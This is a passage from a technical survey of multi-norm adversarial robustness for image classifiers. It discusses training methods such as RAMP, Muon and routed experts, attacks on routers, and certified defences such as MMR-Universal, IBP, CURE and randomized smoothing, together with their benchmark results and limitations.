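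$$A_{ij} = \frac{(\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]^{-1})_{ij}}{\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]^{-1})_{ii}\,(\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]^{-1})_{jj}}}$$

Training adds α times the sum of the squared entries of A to the loss, once for clean images and once for perturbed ones. For two activations with correlation 0.8, the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8² = 3.28, compared with the minimum of 2 when they are uncorrelated.

The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with RAMP, at an ℓ1 radius of 12.

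| ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii | Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 2/255 | RAMP | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 0.5, 2/255 | RAMP + S2O | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 1.5, 8/255 | RAMP | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| 1.5, 8/255 | RAMP + S2O | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

The gains of 0.8 and 0.4 points are about as large as the variation between RAMP's runs at the usual radii, and Jin and colleagues report no error bars. Their RAMP results are identical to those in the 2024 paper, so any difference between the two training set-ups could also contribute to the gains.

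Results in a single norm suggest that the gain comes from less overfitting, which would help in any norm. With ordinary ℓ∞ training and α = 0.3, the gap between training and test accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 9.6 points to 5.1. The measured gain also depends on the attack used for testing. At this α, accuracy under PGD rose from 52.8% to 54.2%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.1% to 46.5%. With α = 0.05, AutoAttack accuracy rose to 48.5%. Jin and colleagues used α = 0.3 for the multi-norm experiments, and a smaller value might do better there too.

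### Muon: a different optimiser

Yan and colleagues kept E-AT's approach of attacking each batch in either ℓ∞ or ℓ1 and changed only the optimiser, to Muon. Muon combines a layer's recent gradients into a matrix M, then replaces M with its polar factor, which keeps the directions of M but sets every singular value to 1. If the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary step moves the weights a hundred times as far along the strongest direction as along the weakest, while Muon moves them equally far along all three.

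In theory, bounded updates make a network less sensitive to small input changes by keeping its weights from growing without limit. Yan and colleagues prove that a layer's spectral norm (its largest singular value) stays below about 1/λ, where λ here is the weight decay, unless it started higher. With their weight decay of 0.0005, this ceiling is 2,000 per layer, far too loose to guarantee any robustness. They describe the bound as a structural property, not a tight certificate.

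The table gives union accuracy for each network's best checkpoint after training on ℓ∞ and ℓ1. AdamW, a common optimiser for transformers, rescales the step for each weight separately.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 40.4% | 36.5% | 39.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 37.7% | 37.2% | 37.9% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-20 | 36.5% | 34.7% | 39.2% | – |
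| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 29.6% | 12.0% | 27.0% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L | 32.5% | 11.2% | 28.2% | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20.2% | 2.5% | 16.2% | – |

Muon beats SGD on only two of the six networks, and SAM beats Muon on the two networks where Yan and colleagues tested both. On ImageNet they used 2,000 validation images and little tuning, so they don't rule out better results at that scale.

Muon also improved the WideResNet-34-20 without reducing the conflict between norms. After ℓ∞ training alone, ℓ∞ accuracy was 41.1% with SGD and 46.6% with Muon. After training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1, it was 36.8% and 40.0%, a drop of 4.3 points with SGD and 6.6 with Muon.

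These results may also be too high in absolute terms. The default attack was ten steps of APGD, and if the test also used it, a full AutoAttack run could only lower the accuracies.

### Several specialists behind a router

Another approach trains a separate model for each norm and combines them. Averaging their outputs is unsafe, as Tramèr and Boneh warned about ensembles. If an ℓ1-trained model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 under an ℓ1 attack and an ℓ∞-trained model gives it 0.01, the average is 0.305, so the combined model can misclassify the input even though the ℓ1-trained model classifies it correctly.

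A router avoids the averaging by choosing one specialist for each input. With the separate ResNet-18s that Croce and Hein trained in 2022, a perfect router would give 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and 59.5% under ℓ1 attack, which matches the no-trade-off benchmark. But the router receives only the perturbed image, and the attacker chooses the perturbation. An ℓ∞ attacker who can steer every image to the ℓ1 specialist faces a model with 22.1% accuracy, and an ℓ1 attacker who can steer every image to the ℓ∞ specialist faces one with 6.3%. A routed model is robust on an image only if, for every permitted perturbation, the specialist the router picks classifies the perturbed image correctly.

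*Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026), by Xu Zhang and Ren Wang, limits this weakness by excluding specialists that are very weak in any norm. MoE stands for mixture of experts, the usual name for networks with routers. The method builds its experts in five steps:

1. Train one model against ℓ1, with weights θ₁, and one against ℓ∞, with weights θ₂.
2. Connect them with a curve through weight space, and train only its bend ω. Each batch picks a random point t on the curve and trains the model there on MSD perturbations from all three norms.

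$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\,\theta_2$$

3. Test models along the curve, and keep those whose accuracy in their worst norm is within 2 points of the best.
4. From these, pick four experts, with the highest clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ accuracy. Copy only the three layers that are most sensitive to attacks from each expert, and share all the other layers.
5. Give each of the three layers its own router, and fine-tune the routers and experts on clean images and MSD perturbations.

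The curve yields many candidate models from two fully trained ones. Models near the ℓ1 end resist ℓ1 attacks best, those near the ℓ∞ end resist ℓ∞ attacks best, and ℓ2 accuracy peaks in between. Training only the 30% of the bend's parameters with the largest initial gradients cut the time for this stage by 36% and lowered average accuracy along the curve by less than one point in every norm.

Zhang and Wang compared the result with MSD and with ERMC, an earlier method for deploying a single model from such a curve. They used a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, and ran AutoAttack in each norm.

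| Dataset and radii (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞) | Method | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (12, 0.5, 8/255) | MSD | 54.72% | 24.85% | 33.16% | 17.63% | 15.21% |
| | ERMC | 55.65% | 17.42% | 35.90% | 18.32% | 15.86% |
| | Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100 (75, 2, 4/255) | MSD | 69.90% | 62.10% | 49.80% | 38.20% | 35.84% |
| | ERMC | 67.22% | 42.18% | 50.68% | 40.46% | 37.52% |
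| | Robust CurveMoE | 73.58% | 67.62% | 54.34% | 41.96% | 39.65% |

The lead over ERMC, the stronger baseline, is 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet-100. Neither comparison includes RAMP, MAX or E-AT. The ℓ1 test on ImageNet-100 is also mild. Its radius of 75 lets an attacker turn 25 black pixels white, less than a third of the number allowed by the common radius of 255. The model's ℓ1 accuracy is only 6 points below its clean accuracy.

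The routed model's larger size could explain part of its lead, because it has four versions of three layers, while each baseline has one. Routing five layers instead of three raised union accuracy to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and 42.93% on ImageNet-100. The ImageNet-100 increase of 3.3 points is larger than the lead over ERMC on that dataset. A single model with as many parameters would be a fairer baseline.

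### Attacking the router

The union accuracies above come from running AutoAttack on the complete model. AutoAttack's gradient attacks are designed to make the final answer wrong, not to push the image towards a weak expert. The model also switches abruptly between experts, so the gradient gives little information about how to cause a switch.

Zhang and Wang separately tested an attack that uses an ℓ∞ perturbation to make the routers choose the ℓ1 expert and make that expert give a wrong answer. They also varied the tolerance in step 3, which sets how weak an expert may be in its worst norm.

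| Tolerance | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack in ℓ∞ | CIFAR-100, attack on router and expert | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack in ℓ∞ | ImageNet-100, attack on router and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 19.71% | 14.58% | 41.96% | 38.18% |
| 5 points | 21.45% | 9.96% | 42.85% | 31.79% |
| 10 points | 22.29% | 9.74% | 47.53% | 15.67% |

As the tolerance grows, the model appears more robust under AutoAttack but becomes less robust to the attack on the router. A defender who tuned the tolerance using AutoAttack would therefore choose the most vulnerable version.

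Even at the strictest tolerance, accuracy under the router attack is lower than the reported union accuracy. Zhang and Wang don't state whether the 14.58% on CIFAR-100 is measured on the whole model's answers or only on those of the targeted expert. If it is measured on the whole model's, true union accuracy is at most 14.58%, below the 15.21% for MSD and the 15.86% for ERMC, and the gain on CIFAR-100 disappears. On ImageNet-100, the corresponding limit of 38.18% would still exceed both baselines, with a margin of 0.7 points over ERMC.

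The test covers only one direction. An ℓ1 attack that steers images to the ℓ∞ expert could lower accuracy more, since ℓ∞-trained models are usually least robust to ℓ1 attacks. To support a claim of union accuracy for a routed model, a tester would need to attack each expert in each norm and also run AutoAttack. An image would count as robust only if the whole model classifies it correctly under every attack.

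## Certified robustness to several norms

The robust accuracies of MSD, RAMP and the routed models are all measured with attacks, so a better attack could lower any of them. A certificate proves, for one image and one threat model, that no perturbation within the radius changes the model's answer, so a better attack cannot invalidate it.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Certified union accuracy requires a proof in every norm. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. An image with no successful attack and no proof is undecided, and the number of undecided images can be very large. In 2019 Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that Wong and Kolter's training method had made certifiably robust in ℓ∞.

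| Norm and radius | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| ℓ2, 0.3 | 97.2% | 0% |
| ℓ1, 1 | 96.4% | 0% |

The attacks almost always failed in ℓ1 and ℓ2, yet the verifier could not prove a single image safe there.

### What a proof in one norm implies for the others

A certificate in one norm also covers any ball in another norm that fits inside the certified ball. For images of CIFAR-10's size, such balls are small. The table gives the largest radius that each certificate covers in the other norms.

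| Certificate | Covers in ℓ1 | Covers in ℓ2 | Covers in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |
| ℓ2 at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ℓ1 at 12 | 12 | 0.22 | 1/255 |
| Usual radii | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |

An ℓ∞ certificate at the usual radius also certifies ℓ2 robustness, but only up to a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In practice, models trained against ℓ∞ attacks reach about 60% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks at 0.5, but this robustness is not certified.

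Running the verifier directly in the second norm often fails too, as the MNIST example shows. Most verifiers work well only when few of the network's ReLU units switch between zero and active inside the ball. Training for ℓ∞ certificates keeps the units stable within the ℓ∞ ball, but they can still switch outside it.

### Enlarging the linear regions

Croce and Hein's 2019 method, MMR-Universal, aims to certify robustness to several norms. A ReLU network is a linear classifier within each region where no unit switches on or off. If the region containing an image is large, the geometry of linear classifiers gives a robustness guarantee.

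Here is an invented network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2 - 0.4$$

At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0.2 and the score is 0.4, so the network picks the positive class. While both units stay active, the score equals 2x₂ − 0.4. The distance from the input to each boundary is the value of the boundary's linear expression at the input, divided by the dual norm of that expression's weights.

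| Boundary | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ = 0, where h₁ switches off | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ = 0, where h₂ switches off | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2x₂ − 0.4 = 0, where the answer changes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the decision boundary is at least as close as the edge of the region, the distance to the boundary is exactly the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network. This is the case in ℓ1, where that distance is 0.2. If the edge is closer, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound, because the network follows a different formula beyond it. In ℓ∞ the edge is closer, so the guarantee is only 0.1, although the network withstands every perturbation smaller than 0.2.

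These two numbers also give a guarantee in every norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The network is linear on both balls, so the convex-hull formula applies exactly. In the example, the formula guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.2/√2, or about 0.14.

In ordinarily trained networks, the regions are far too small for this to be useful. MMR-Universal adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes the boundaries away from each training image. For the k nearest region edges, with distances d₁ in ℓ1 and d∞ in ℓ∞, the penalty is

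$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\lambda_1\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_{1,i}}{\gamma_1}\Big)+\lambda_\infty\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_{\infty,i}}{\gamma_\infty}\Big)\right]$$

A second sum of the same form covers the decision boundaries with the wrong classes. The targets γ₁ and γ∞ were usually one to two times the test radii. With γ∞ = 0.2, the edge at ℓ∞ distance 0.1 in the example adds 0.5λ∞ before averaging, and the edge at 0.5 adds nothing. Croce and Hein began with the nearest edges of 20% of the hidden units and reduced this share to 5% during training. Pushing many edges at once enlarges the regions faster and also helps verifiers that analyze points outside the image's own region.

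### Certified results in 2019

The theorem motivates the penalty, but the published figures come from two stronger verifiers. One, by Wong and Kolter, replaces the network with a simpler outer approximation and works in all three norms. The other, by Tjeng and co-authors, solves the problem exactly, but is fast enough only in ℓ∞. The table compares MMR-Universal with MAX training. Croce and Hein measured clean accuracy on each full test set and the other figures on its first 1,000 images. (They report errors, and the accuracies here are 100% minus those errors.)

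| Dataset (ε1, ε2, ε∞) | MAX: clean | MAX: union under attack | MAX: certified union | MMR-Universal: clean | MMR-Universal: union under attack | MMR-Universal: certified union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1, 0.3, 0.1) | 99.2% | 95.1% | 0% | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (1, 0.3, 0.1) | 85.9% | 70.4% | 0% | 81.4% | 56.5% | 47.1% |
| Traffic signs (3, 0.2, 4/255) | 91.2% | 54.8% | 0% | 84.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
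| CIFAR-10 (2, 0.1, 2/255) | 64.6% | 42.9% | 0% | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

Of the eleven training schemes that Croce and Hein compared, only MMR-Universal had a useful certified union accuracy on all four datasets. On traffic signs, its certified accuracy of 47.6% was higher than the accuracy under attack of every other model except the MAX model. New attacks can only lower the other models' figures, so they cannot reverse this ranking.

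The 8.4-point gap on MNIST between 79.2% and 87.6% comes from the ℓ1 proofs. For ℓ∞, where the exact verifier works, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are both 87.6%. For ℓ1, certified accuracy is 79.2% and accuracy under attack is 93.6%, and some of the images that were neither certified nor successfully attacked are probably robust.

The method has only been shown to work on small networks at small radii. The network had two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 100 units, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 53.0%. Croce and Hein tried a larger architecture but found no significant improvement. They certified the larger network with the looser verifier alone, since verification takes more computation as networks grow, and its certified union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.1%. The ℓ1 radius of 2 is too small for an attacker to turn even one black pixel white, which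 requires an ℓ1 distance of 3.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies robustness with less computation. It replaces each input with the range of values an attacker could give it, then computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights, and the lower bound uses the opposite ends. The image is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class.

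For the two-unit network above and the same input, IBP gives the following ranges at two ℓ∞ radii.

| | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| h₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| h₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Score according to IBP | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| True range of the score | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

At 0.05 the whole range is positive, which proves that the answer can't change. The answer can't change at 0.15 either, but IBP fails to prove it. Its lowest score combines h₁ = 0.7, which needs x₁ at its minimum, with h₂ = 0.5, which needs x₁ at its maximum, so no single input produces both. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the training loss has to include the bounds to keep them tight. Large weights widen the ranges, so this training tends to shrink the weights, which leaves the network less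 able to fit clean images.

For an ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball, only the first layer is different. The range of each first-layer sum extends by the radius times the dual norm of its weights.

### CURE

CURE is a family of certified training methods for several norms. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, introduced it, and the journal version followed in 2026. It trains for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates, either from scratch or by fine-tuning a model that already has certificates in one norm. Verification in ℓ1 comes only afterwards. Two additions are meant to reduce the conflict between the norms:

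- Bound alignment is the certified counterpart of RAMP's pairing. Suppose the correct class has a guaranteed lead over its strongest rival of 0.5 for the ℓ∞ ball and −0.1 for the ℓ2 ball. The image then has a certificate in ℓ∞ but not in ℓ2, and doesn't count towards the union. A penalty on the difference between the two sets of bounds pushes the network to treat the two balls alike. The motivation is the group's bound on union error.
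- Gradient projection adds part of the clean-image update, as RAMP does, which should recover some of the accuracy that tight bounds cost.

Compared with a model trained for ℓ∞ certificates alone, CURE raises certified union accuracy by 32.0 percentage points on MNIST, 25.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The abstract of the journal version reads as if these gains were CURE's accuracies.

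| Dataset | ℓ∞-trained model | Best CURE model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 38.5% | 70.5% | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 29.3% | 25.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 12.9% | 23.5% | 10.6 |

The gain from CURE depends heavily on the radii. Jiang and colleagues found almost no gain in a separate test at small radii, so a defender who expects only small perturbations may benefit little from it. These accuracies also cannot be ranked against MMR-Universal's, because MMR-Universal used different training norms and radii.

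The CURE models also did better on CIFAR-10 against perturbations they had not trained on. The gains were 6.8 points for geometric changes and 16.0 points for patches, which alter one area of the image. Each gain came from a different variant of CURE, so one model may not achieve both.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds inside the network. It classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the certified ℓ2 radius is

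$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here p₁ is a lower bound on how often the classifier predicts the top class under noise, p₂ is an upper bound for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.64. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 ball of this radius contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 2.9/255.

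Other kinds of noise give certificates in other norms. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) combine the certificates from different noise distributions and train with a new kind of noise, which increased the average certified radius in both ℓ1 and ℓ2. Smoothing works with almost any architecture, but each prediction requires many runs of the model, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

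### Is the conflict larger in certified accuracy?

Training for robustness in one norm improves certified accuracy in other norms much less than it improves accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with Wong and Kolter's ℓ∞ method had 48.1% union accuracy under Croce and Hein's attacks but 0% certified union accuracy. Adding adversarial training in the missing norm doesn't help with certification. On MNIST, a network trained with the linear-region penalty in ℓ1 and adversarial training in ℓ∞ had 90.6% union accuracy under attack, three points more than MMR-Universal, but 0% certified union accuracy.

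These zeros reflect the verifier's weakness as well as the model's, so they exaggerate the conflict. A better measure is how much certified ℓ∞ accuracy a model loses when the same kind of training also has to cover ℓ1. Compared with the linear-region penalty in ℓ∞ alone, MMR-Universal lost 2.8 points on CIFAR-10, 6.4 on MNIST and 10.7 on Fashion-MNIST, and gained 2.6 on traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 loss is similar to the two to five points of ℓ∞ accuracy under attack that multi-norm adversarial training loses, though it was measured at a quarter of the radius. Compared with Wong and Kolter's ℓ∞ training, which is better at certifying ℓ∞, the loss on CIFAR-10 is 15.8 points. It's unclear how much of that is due to the conflict and how much to the choice of method.

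*Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification don't fundamentally conflict, because under mild assumptions about the data there is a perfectly accurate and robust function that is also easy to certify. No such function exists for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, so the argument helps with several norms only if natural images don't have the same conflict between norms.

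### When a certificate is worth its cost

On CIFAR-10, the MAX model in Croce and Hein's comparison has 42.9% union accuracy under attack, while MMR-Universal has a certified union accuracy of 35.4%. For robustness alone, MMR-Universal is the better choice if stronger attacks would lower the MAX model's accuracy by more than 7.5 points. The chance of this is close to even, because the comparison used attacks from 2019, and Croce and Hein's stronger ℓ1 attack from 2021 lowered the ℓ1 accuracy of three multi-norm models by 3 to 7 points. But MMR-Universal's clean accuracy is also 11.6 points lower, which affects every user even without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, stronger attacks would have to lower accuracy by 23.3 points, so choosing MMR-Universal is much harder to justify.

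The share of inputs a defender can certify also depends on how good the verifier is. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that three verifiers certified 12.31%, 52.31% and 86.15% of inputs on one small network at a radius of 0.1. The second took 0.31 minutes and the third 329 minutes, while the fastest method to match the third took 45 minutes. The percentages fit a sample of only 65 inputs, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. Two certified accuracies are comparable only if they come from the same verifier with the same time limit.

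Software errors can also invalidate a proof. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes two bugs in a published certifier and a third weakness caused by floating-point rounding. Someone who controlled a model's initial weights could exploit one of the bugs to make the certifier accept non-robust points as robust.

Even a correct certificate gives less security than its name suggests. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate only measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. In a benchmark, the tester knows the correct labels and can discard certificates for wrong answers. The correct labels aren't known in deployment, where an image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for its wrong label. ℓp certificates also don't usually cover rotations or shifts,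 and an attacker who can see the certified radii learns where not to search. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate. A defender can therefore send uncertified inputs to a person or a slower system. With MMR-Universal on CIFAR-10, these could be about 18% to 65% of inputs, depending on how many of its wrong answers also have certificates.
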